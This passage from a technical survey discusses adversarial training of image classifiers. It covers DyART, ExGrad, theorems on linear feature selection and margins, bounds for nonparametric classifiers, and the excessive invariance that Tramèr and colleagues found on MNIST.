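| DyART, $\alpha = 8$ | 86.36% | 53.93% | 20.08% |

At 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than adversarial training's, with almost the same standard accuracy. The gain on Tiny ImageNet was similar, from 16.46% to 18.02%. Each DyART update takes about twice as long, at 1,171 milliseconds on a ResNet-18 compared with 531 for adversarial training.

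The gain probably does not come from favouring small margins. An image's influence on the update is proportional to the slope of $h$, which has magnitude $e^{-\alpha r}$. With $\alpha = 3$, an image at the cutoff has 83% as much influence as one on the boundary. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives all images within the cutoff equal influence, and this changed robust accuracy at 8/255 by no more than the variation between runs. Raising $\alpha$ to 8, which favours small margins more strongly, increased standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

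DyART reduced the conflicting movements. In the ordinarily trained starting network, the boundary moved toward 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255 under adversarial training, but only 15.3% under DyART. Nearly halving these movements gained only 1.5 points, which suggests that they are not a major obstacle to robustness. By comparison, ten million generated training images raised DyART's robust accuracy by about nine points.

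In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which parts of DyART matter. They started from a simpler loss, proposed by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018, which estimates the margin at an image by dividing the true class's lead by the size of that lead's gradient. They added parts of DyART to this loss and trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the most robust version of each at 8/255. APGD-CE is a refined form of PGD and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

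| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training and exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB margins | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB margins and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
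| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues' AutoAttack results do not support their conclusion that a period of ordinary training and the exponential cost both improve robustness. The network with both additions had an accuracy of 49.26% under APGD-CE, but the full AutoAttack suite found adversarial examples for nearly all the images. The boundary was still within 8/255 of these images, and the training had only made it harder for APGD-CE to find.

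Only full DyART moved the boundary far enough to withstand the whole suite. The researchers suspect that its more accurate margin gradient is the reason, since better estimates of the margin itself did not help. This is plausible because DyART computes the gradient at the boundary point, whereas the simple loss uses values at the image and can improve those values without moving the boundary. But they reached this explanation by elimination and did not test DyART with a less accurate gradient and everything else unchanged, so the combination of parts could also be the cause.

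### Gradients from unperturbed and perturbed images

The gradients that make up an update can conflict, as images can. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExGrad* that an update can lower the loss on a batch and still reduce the true class's lead on some of the batch's adversarial examples. They therefore measured how different gradients affect that lead.

For each batch, the method computes three gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. The first uses the unperturbed images, and the second uses their adversarial examples. The third also uses the adversarial examples, but after shifting the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, a technique known as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The method takes a small trial step along each gradient, records how the leads on the adversarial examples change, and restores the weights. It then combines the gradients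 in the way it predicts will improve these leads most, prioritizing examples with a small or negative lead. The three coefficients must add up to 1, but any of them may be negative. A setting called the radius limits their size.

On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.8, the method gave the gradient from unperturbed images a negative coefficient in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and soon in almost every batch. So once the update included the other two gradients, subtracting some of the gradient from unperturbed images improved the predicted leads.

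The updates can still favor the unperturbed images, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the subtracted one. At a radius of 1, the average coefficients of the best networks were −0.326, 0.601 and 0.725. If each of the last two gradients had a component along the first gradient that was half as long as the first gradient itself, the update would contain a net amount of the first gradient equal to $-0.326 + 0.5 \times 1.326$, or about 0.34. In the last 50 epochs, the measured net amount averaged 0.73 at a radius of 0.8 and 0.27 at a radius of 1. It was negative in less than 1% of batches at either radius.

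In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues fixed the coefficient of the gradient from unperturbed images and let the method choose the other two coefficients. Lowering the fixed coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.53% to 57.40% and reduced standard accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%. This fits the observation that margins shrink in ordinary training. Fitting the unperturbed images more closely improves standard accuracy but makes the network less resistant to perturbations.

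The lead on an adversarial example is a difference between logits, not a distance to the boundary, so doubling all the logits doubles the lead without moving the boundary. The table compares the method with AWP alone on a smaller wide residual network.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
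| ExGrad, radius 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, radius 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, radius 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

With a larger radius, the networks resisted PGD better but AutoAttack less well, so improving the leads on PGD examples did not move the boundary beyond the budget for more images. The method did better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where a radius of 0.8 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.78% to 27.53% and also improved standard accuracy. For every method, Ye and colleagues kept the version of the network that scored best under PGD on the test images, so all these figures may be slightly too high.

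### Averages, single images and single updates

Adversarial training keeps the boundary farther from the training samples, on average, than ordinary training does, but this average margin does not always grow during training. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell slightly after the first epoch even with adversarial training, and stayed high only relative to the ordinary network's.

The claim fails for individual images. Both ordinary and adversarial training move the boundary towards misclassified images, and adversarial training can also leave an image on the wrong side when ordinary training would not. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, adversarial training lowered DenseNet-121's standard accuracy by just over ten points, so at least a tenth of the test images were on the correct side of the ordinary network's boundary but the wrong side of the adversarially trained network's. The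 same is probably true of some training images. The evidence is incomplete for images that remain correctly classified, because neither Mickisch and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report how individual margins changed over a whole run.

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from images on average because, over many updates, the gains in distance outweigh the losses. A single update does not move the boundary away from every image. In the two networks that Xu and colleagues examined, it failed to do so for close to a third of the vulnerable images.

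The explanation by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concerns margins in the directions of features that the network stops using, so it does not require every margin to grow at every step. The studies of training over time did not measure those margins. Measuring high-frequency margins after each epoch on CIFAR-10 would show when the network stops using high-frequency features and whether the boundary recedes in those directions at the same time.

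## Theorems on which features training selects

Experiments can show which features a particular network used, but not that training had to select them. Researchers have proved results about feature selection for simpler models, mostly linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. Adversarial training can make these models drop their fragile features, depending on the norm and size of the attack budget. A network can also stay sensitive to directions that contain no information about the class, which conflicts with a literal reading of the invariance bias.

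### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a sample with label $y$, which is +1 or −1, the score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $y\,(w \cdot \delta)$. The dual norm of $w$, written $\|w\|_*$, is the largest value that $w \cdot \delta$ can reach when $\delta$ has a norm of at most 1. An attack of size $r$ can therefore lower the score by $r$ times the dual norm:

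$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \, y\, w \cdot (x + \delta) = y\, w \cdot x - r\,\|w\|_*.$$

Because the loss rises as the score falls, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at this lower score. The attack succeeds when the lower score reaches zero, so a correctly classified sample has margin $y\,(w \cdot x)/\|w\|_*$.

For an $\ell_2$ attack, the dual norm is also the $\ell_2$ norm, and the worst perturbation points along $w$ or against it. An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every coordinate by $r$ in the direction that lowers the score, so the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For $w = (3, 4)$ and $r = 0.5$, an $\ell_2$ attack lowers the score by 2.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers it by 3.5.

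The reduction is the same for every sample, so adversarial training of a linear classifier amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, each unit of weight lowers the score by $r$, however strong the feature is. A feature that adds less than $r$ to the score per unit of weight therefore lowers the score overall.

### The limit of gradient descent

When a flat boundary can separate the classes, the cross-entropy loss has no minimum, because lengthening a $w$ that separates them always lowers the loss. The weights keep growing throughout training, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that under gradient descent their direction converges to that of a support vector machine, the linear classifier with the largest minimum $\ell_2$ margin.

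*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to adversarial training. Its theorems assume two linearly separable classes, a boundary through the origin and the loss $e^{-y\,w \cdot x}$, which behaves like cross-entropy when scores are large. They also assume that gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ and that the attack finds the exact worst perturbation at every step. The perturbation budget must be smaller than $\gamma$, the largest minimum margin any linear classifier can reach on the training data, measured in the attack's norm.

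Under these conditions, $\ell_2$ attacks leave the limit direction unchanged. An $\ell_2$ attack reduces every sample's margin by $r$, whatever the weights are, so the classifier with the largest minimum margin before the attack still has the largest one after it. The proof also assumes that the support vectors span the input space.

Adversarial training can approach that direction much faster. After $T$ steps, its error in direction is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. At a million steps, these expressions equal 0.001 and 0.07. The faster rate requires a budget close to $\gamma$, and the budget must be closer still when more steps are planned.

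A linear classifier trained with small $\ell_2$ attacks therefore ends up using the same features, in the same proportions, as an ordinarily trained one. The abrupt switch between features in the two-feature synthetic dataset can occur only with a nonlinear model or another norm. The theorem does not cover the earlier frequency example, in which an $\ell_2$ attack changed a linear classifier's weights from 1:40 to 1:0.2, because no linear classifier separates that example's overlapping classes.

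### An example with an attack on every coordinate

For attacks in other norms, Li and colleagues proved that the limit direction does depend on the attack. It is the direction of the shortest $w$ that still gives every sample a score of at least 1 after the attack:

$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge r\,\|w\|_* + 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Their main theorem covers norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and they handle the $\ell_\infty$ norm itself by approximation.

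Take a dataset with two samples, $(3, 1, 1, 1, 1)$ with label +1 and $(-3, -1, -1, -1, -1)$ with label −1. It has one strong feature and four weak ones, each of which separates the classes. Multiplying a sample by its label gives the same vector in both cases, so there is only one condition to meet. For non-negative weights and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $r$, it becomes

$$(3 - r)\,w_1 + (1 - r)(w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5) \ge 1.$$

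The shortest solution has weights proportional to $(3 - r,\, 1 - r,\, 1 - r,\, 1 - r,\, 1 - r)$ when $r < 1$. Ordinary training gives weights proportional to the sample. If the weights equal the sample, its score is $9 + 4 = 13$ and the weights add up to 7, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin is 13/7, about 1.86. The last two columns of the table give directional margins, for perturbations confined to the strong feature or to the four weak ones.

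| Attack size $r$ | Weights, up to scale | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin, strong feature | $\ell_2$ margin, weak features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.86 | 3.61 | 4.33 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.11 | 3.53 | 3.80 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | (2.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.19 | 33.5 |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | No boundary |

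At $w = 0$ no perturbation affects the loss, so the first update uses the original samples and gives weights in the ratio 3 : 1. After that, an attack of size 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from every feature, so each update adds a multiple of $(2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and the ratio drifts towards 5 : 1. An attack of size 1 reduces the weak features to zero, so their weights stop growing. The strong feature's weight continues to grow, so the weak features' share of the total tends to zero. A larger attack reverses the sign of the weak features, and the updates then push their weights down until they hover around zero.

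This reproduces much of the mechanism that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proposed. An attack of size 0.5 moves a sample an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 in the weak directions, but the margin in those directions grows by 3.

The example differs from the experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues in two ways, however. In the example, the weak features fade gradually as the attack grows, with no sudden switch. The researchers also trained their image networks with $\ell_2$ attacks, which would not have changed the direction of $w$ in the example. The growth of the high-frequency margins on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something the linear theorem leaves out, such as the networks' nonlinearity or images with margins smaller than the budget.

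### The choice of optimiser

Training without any attack can also produce the same weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines two earlier results about linear classifiers on separable data. The first is that the classifier with the largest minimum margin in a given norm also has the smallest dual norm among those that give every sample a score of at least 1. The second is a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues on steepest descent, a family of optimisers that includes gradient descent. Together, these results imply that, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, each of these optimisers converges to the classifier that is most robust to attacks in one particular norm.

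Gradient descent gives the greatest robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, gives the greatest robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In the five-feature example, it would change only the first weight and reach an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 3 on unperturbed samples. Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, would give all five features equal weight. The resulting classifier is the most robust to $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of the changes to all coordinates, but its $\ell_\infty$ margin is only 7/5.

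The features a linear classifier uses depend on its architecture as well as on the position of the samples. Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on linear convolutional networks favours weights concentrated on few frequencies, which makes the networks resistant to attacks that can change each frequency only by a limited amount. The limit is the same for all frequencies, so the result does not explain a preference for low ones.

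### Budgets above and below a sample's margin

When the budget exceeds $\gamma$, no linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training sample. Li and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss then has a finite minimum and that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. In this case, even $\ell_2$ attacks can change the direction of $w$.

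The example from the discussion of average margins, which has ten samples in each class, shows the effect. The positive class has nine samples at $(4, 0)$ and one at $(0, 3)$, and the negative class is its mirror image through the origin. Ordinary training tends to the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, where every sample has a margin of 2.4 and none withstands an $\ell_2$ attack of size 3. Minimising the worst-case exponential loss for that attack gives the direction $(0.96, 0.28)$. The nine samples at the same point in each class then have a margin of 3.84 and withstand the attack, while the tenth has a margin of 0.84. Adversarial training thus raises robust accuracy from 0% to 90% by increasing the margins of nine samples in each class and reducing the margin of the hardest one.

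Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved a related result for a single sample in any network. They define the loss as the highest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit, and assume that an update lowers the maximum loss within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the sample. The update's effect on the margin depends on how large the margin was beforehand.

An update that raises the true class's smallest lead within the budget cannot shrink a margin that equals the budget. It may shrink a larger margin, but that margin will still exceed the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the true class leads by $2 - t$ at a distance $t$ from the sample. An update that changes the lead to $3 - 1.8t$ raises the smallest lead within the budget from 1 to 1.2, but it reduces the margin, the distance at which the lead reaches zero, from 2 to 1.67.

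If the margin was smaller than the budget, the theorem does not guarantee that the margin won't shrink. For example, with a lead of $1 - t$ and a budget of 3, the margin is 1 and the worst lead is −2. Changing the lead to $0.5 - 2t/3$ improves the worst lead to −1.5 but reduces the margin to 0.75. Ding and colleagues describe adversarial training as maximising a lower bound on the margin when the budget is too small and an upper bound when it is too large. The theorem establishes only that these bounds do not fall.

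This partly explains why, in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a single update moved the boundary closer to almost a third of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. All of those images had margins below the training budget, so an update could have reduced their margins even while lowering their worst-case loss. Conflicts between images in the same batch are another possible cause, because the theorem assumes that the update helps each sample considered.

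Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training perturbs each correctly classified image just far enough to reach the boundary, so that the budget matches the margin, and skips images whose margin already exceeds a cutoff. Ding and colleagues compared it with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, five times the usual one. At the end of PGD training, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images had margins below 0.05. With MMA training the share was 20.4%, so adapting the budget reduced the number of abandoned images but did not eliminate them.

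The theorem also suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it as the margins grow. With a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget of 24/255, PGD training failed, with a standard accuracy of 10.90%. When the researchers instead raised the budget to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, standard accuracy reached 58.36%, and accuracy under a combination of PGD attacks at 8/255 was 41.13%.

### Directions that cost no accuracy to defend

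Giving up a feature can lower standard accuracy, but some directions contain no useful information. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect on accuracy for linear classifiers. In its model, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and a fixed vector $\theta_0$, called the teacher, determines the labels, with or without noise. The classifier minimises a convex worst-case loss with an $\ell_2$ penalty on its weights, and the attack may have a larger budget in some directions than in others. The paper derives exact error rates in the limit where the number of samples $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ grow at a fixed ratio.

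When the labels have no noise, the standard error is the angle between the learned weights and the teacher's weights, divided by 180°, after scaling each direction by how much the data vary in it. An angle of 18° means an error of 10%. The robust error also includes inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that the attack can push across the boundary. Turning the learned weights towards directions in which the attack is weak reduces the number of these inputs, but it can increase the angle to the teacher's weights.

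If the attack acts mainly in directions perpendicular to the teacher, strong enough adversarial training lowers the robust error until it equals the standard error. The labels do not depend on those directions, so any weight there comes from chance patterns in the sample, and the classifier loses nothing by dropping it. If the attack acts along the teacher, robustness and accuracy conflict, and there is a single best training strength. Tanner and colleagues found these two cases by solving their equations numerically for large samples, and do not state the result as a separate theorem.

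They do prove a result about two groups of features, one of which varies more and so withstands the attack better. Shifting the defence further towards the fragile group leaves fewer inputs within the attack's reach but raises the standard error. For small enough attacks, the robust error still falls. If all the features are of one kind, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful, because its effect on both errors shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. This agrees with the result of Li and colleagues, since the attack is then an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack and does not favour one feature over another.

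By this standard, defending against perturbations along most of the high-frequency directions that ordinary networks use in CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy, because the features there help with classification. Accuracy would not fall if a network were defended along the noise directions in the single-feature synthetic dataset.

### Directions the data do not fill

The invariance bias implies that a network should ignore directions without class information. For one kind of uninformative direction, a theorem shows the opposite. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied training data that do not vary at all in some directions. Their network has $m$ hidden units and computes

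$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x).$$

The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$, which start as random numbers with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

Each gradient update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all inputs lie in a subspace $P$, so do all the updates, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ never changes. The trained network therefore keeps its random initial response to those directions.

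Suppose that $P$ leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unfilled and that $k$ of the hidden units are active at an input $x_0$ in $P$. With a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to $P$ has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

A matching theorem shows that the length is at most twice this value. In the low-pass version of CIFAR-10, three-quarters of the 3,072 dimensions are unfilled. If half of the hidden units are active, the gradient's length in the unfilled directions is between 0.43 and 0.87. For an input with a score of 1, a linear estimate then places the boundary only 1.2 to 2.3 away along these directions, which carry no information about the class.

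A large gradient does not prove that the boundary is so close, because the network may curve. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a perturbation perpendicular to $P$ can reverse the answer, and that one direction works for inputs throughout $P$. Its length is at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\; N(x_0)\, \frac{m}{k'}\, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

for an input with a positive score, where $k'$ is the number of active hidden units with negative output weights. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for low-pass CIFAR-10 allows at most seven hidden units. If about a quarter of the units count towards $k'$, the bound for a score of 1 is 52, nearly as long as a typical input in the theorem's scaling. The theorem shows how the distance grows with the dimensions but does not place the boundary near real images.

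The researchers trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, and on random points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. They divided the first layer's initial weights by different factors and used PGD to estimate the distance from 200 points to the decision boundary. Smaller initial weights increased this distance in directions outside the data's subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed it within the subspace.

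An $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights has a similar effect. With penalty $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, each update multiplies the leftover weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and no gradient from the data restores them. $T$ updates therefore multiply the upper bound on the unwanted gradient by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$.

This may explain why the low-pass CIFAR-10 networks had such large margins at the missing frequencies, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained them with weight decay. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a penalty of 0.0005 and 391 updates per epoch, the leftover weights would keep 38% of their initial size after 50 epochs and 2% after 200. The missing frequencies might then have lost their influence because of the penalty rather than a general tendency to ignore uninformative directions.

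The theorem may not carry over to those networks, which were deep and convolutional. A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, and small patches of a low-pass image can vary in every direction even though the whole image cannot. The updates could then change all of the first layer's weights. Repeating the low-pass experiment without weight decay would show how much of the invariance depends on it. Until then, the experiment is also weaker evidence against the dimpled manifold model, which places the boundary close to the images in the directions in which they do not vary.

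The single-feature synthetic dataset gave a large noise margin without weight decay, but its noise filled all of the uninformative directions. A network that responded strongly to the noise would have had a higher loss on some training samples, so the updates could reduce that response. The invariance bias therefore seems to require either that the data vary in the uninformative direction or that something else, such as a penalty or small initial weights, limits the network's response to that direction. Natural images barely meet the first condition. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10 contain 95% of the variation.

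### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020) traces adversarial examples to a different kind of leftover weight, one that builds up during training. A hidden unit learns one main feature but also acquires small weights on many others. These small weights hardly affect its response to ordinary inputs because their contributions mostly cancel, but an attack can make these contributions add up and change the answer. Adversarial training removes the small weights and leaves the main features largely intact. Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for a network with one hidden layer, trained from random initial weights on inputs that are sparse combinations of hidden features plus noise.

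They also tested the idea in deeper layers of convolutional networks. They trained each network adversarially for 50 epochs, ordinarily for another 50, and then adversarially again until it was as robust as after the first stage. In the last two stages, they froze the layers below a chosen depth at their robust weights and trained only the rest. Ordinary training still reduced robust accuracy to 0%, so robust features in the early layers were not enough to keep the network robust. This agrees with the experiments on catastrophic overfitting, where a network returned to easy features once the attack stopped working.

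The $\ell_\infty$ example shows a simple form of purification, because the attack removed the small weights and kept the large one. Purification removes small contributions that helped very little, whereas in the account of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, adversarial training makes a network stop using features that help it classify. Either process could produce larger margins in many directions, so margins alone cannot show which one caused them.

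The filtering experiments favour the loss of useful features as the explanation on CIFAR-10. Deleting the high frequencies of test images made ordinary networks much less accurate. Filtering is not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, so it would be unlikely to line up many small mixtures by accident. Both processes may occur in the same network, since Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training removes irregular blind spots and also reduces reliance on shared features.

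### Limits for any classifier

The disproportion between a small attack and a large change in the boundary may not be unique to neural networks. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) asked in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* how robust any classifier can be, regardless of its form or training method, when an attack can move an input by up to $r$ in $\ell_2$ norm.

They compare everything with the lowest standard error that any classifier could reach if it knew the true probabilities. Let $\mathcal{E}_0$ be a classifier's standard error above this minimum and $\mathcal{E}_r$ its robust error above the same minimum. Let $B_r$ be the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point to which the classifier gives the other answer. For two classes, every classifier $f$ satisfies

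$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f)\big) \le \mathcal{E}_r(f) \le \mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f).$$

A robust classifier therefore needs high accuracy and a boundary with few inputs near it. These aims conflict where the more probable class changes over a short distance. Suppose that, along one direction, the probability of the first class is about $h$ above one half over a stretch of width $h$, and about $h$ below one half over the next stretch. A classifier that predicts the same class on both stretches has a standard error about $h^2$ higher than one that predicts the more probable class on each. But the second classifier needs a boundary between the stretches, and an attack can reach that boundary from a region of width about $r$.

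Ignoring the change is better when $h^2$ is smaller than $r$. With constants left out, this means that for an attack of size 0.01, it is better to ignore changes narrower than 0.1, ten times the attack's size. So even an ideal classifier with complete knowledge of the data may have to remove parts of its boundary that are much farther apart than the attack can move an input. The argument does not involve gradient descent or assume that networks are sensitive to where their training samples lie.

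Zhang and colleagues turned this into rates for the smallest worst-case error. They assume that the class probability varies smoothly, with a smoothness of $\beta$ (a value of 1 means that it has a bounded slope). An exponent $\alpha$ describes how rare ambiguous inputs are, since the share of inputs whose class probability is within $t$ of one half may be at most proportional to $t^\alpha$. The inputs must also fill the whole unit cube, with a density bounded above and below, and the theorem restricts the combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $d$. When all directions are equally smooth and $\alpha\beta$ is below 1, the best achievable excess robust error is of the order

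$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}} + r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}.$$

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second. For $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the second term is $r^{3/4}$, or about 0.03 for an attack of size 0.01. If smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines the order of this term.

The rates are of little use for predicting values on photographs, because natural images fill almost none of the pixel space, which violates the density assumption. With 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 samples, the first term would also be about 0.995, before any constant factor. The researchers leave open whether their measure of boundary susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than others.

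Under similar assumptions, with $\beta$ at most 1, they also proved that a learner cannot always achieve the best rates for standard and robust error at the same time. In one dimension, with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and an attack of size $n^{-1/2}$, the best excess robust error falls as $n^{-3/8}$. If the learner must keep its excess standard error at the order of $n^{-1/2}$, the best possible rate, its excess robust error falls only as $n^{-1/3}$. The ratio between these two robust errors grows without limit but very slowly, reaching about 1.8 at a million samples, ignoring constants.

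## Accuracy lost to excessive invariance

A classifier can lose accuracy when it ignores a useful feature. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, adversarial training lowered DenseNet-121's standard accuracy by about ten points. If adversarial training works by making the network ignore features, at least part of this loss should come from ignoring useful ones. The mechanism also predicts a less visible failure called excessive invariance, in which an image changes enough to belong to another class but the network's prediction stays the same.

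### Images that change class while the answer stays the same

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this failure on MNIST. They write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the true class of an input, which in practice is the class that people assign to it, and $\bot$ for an input that people cannot assign to any class. Let $F(x)$ be the network's answer for a correctly classified image $x$. An invariance-based adversarial example within a budget $\epsilon$ is an image $x^*$ for which

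$$F(x^*) = F(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

An ordinary adversarial example made from a handwritten 3 still looks like a 3 to people, but the network classifies it as another digit. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed 20 of the 784 pixels of a 3 so that people see a 5. An excessively invariant network still classifies the changed image as a 3.

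Robust accuracy does not detect this error because it compares the answer on a perturbed image with the original label. An answer of 3 therefore counts as correct even though the image now shows a 5.

### The human labelling study

The researchers made their altered digits without using any of the networks they later tested. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes in size.

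One version of the attack kept the $\ell_0$ norm, the number of changed pixels, small. It found the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the brightness range, grouped them into clusters, and tried copying only some of the clusters. A generative network trained to model each digit scored the candidates. This refinement halved the number of changed pixels on average, to about 26 in the successful images. The other version moved each pixel towards its value in the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4, a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

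Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label. The automated attack succeeded on 55% of the digits when it changed a few pixels, on 21% at a budget of 0.3, and on 37% at 0.4. The hand-made alterations succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

The table shows how often four networks agreed with people on the successful automated alterations. Binary-ABS is a defence that does not use adversarial training.

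| Alteration | Ordinary network | PGD training, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | PGD training, $\ell_2$ 2 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

The robust networks agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did on every kind of alteration, but the samples are small. At 0.3, the percentages are consistent with a set of about 21 images, of which the ordinary network classified seven correctly. It misclassified the other 14, so a network can fail on such images even without adversarial training.

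Stronger evidence that robust training contributes is that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less. A network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% under an attack of 0.3, yet it did worse than an ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Its excessive invariance therefore extended further than its protection, which ended not far above 0.2. Even training budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to the altered digits.

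A formal guarantee does not prevent the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2019 defence has a proof that the network gives at least 87% of the test digits their original label under every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the perturbation. Across all 100 digits that the automated attack altered by 0.4, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

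### Why no single budget matches human judgement

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict is unavoidable with any simple measure of distance. They say a distance is aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The $\ell_p$ norms do not meet this definition. Shifting a vertical stroke sideways by 2 pixels, when it is 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, changes 80 pixels and leaves the digit the same, whereas changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

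Suppose that the nearest image of another class lies at a distance $\epsilon^*$ from $x$, and that some image of the same class as $x$ lies farther away. Training with a budget of at most $\epsilon^*$ doesn't require the network to classify the farther image correctly, so the network may still be too sensitive. If the network doesn't change its prediction under any perturbation up to a budget above $\epsilon^*$, it must give the nearest image of the other class the same label as $x$, which is wrong.

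The researchers also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could keep a single labelled image per class and give every new image the label of the nearest one.

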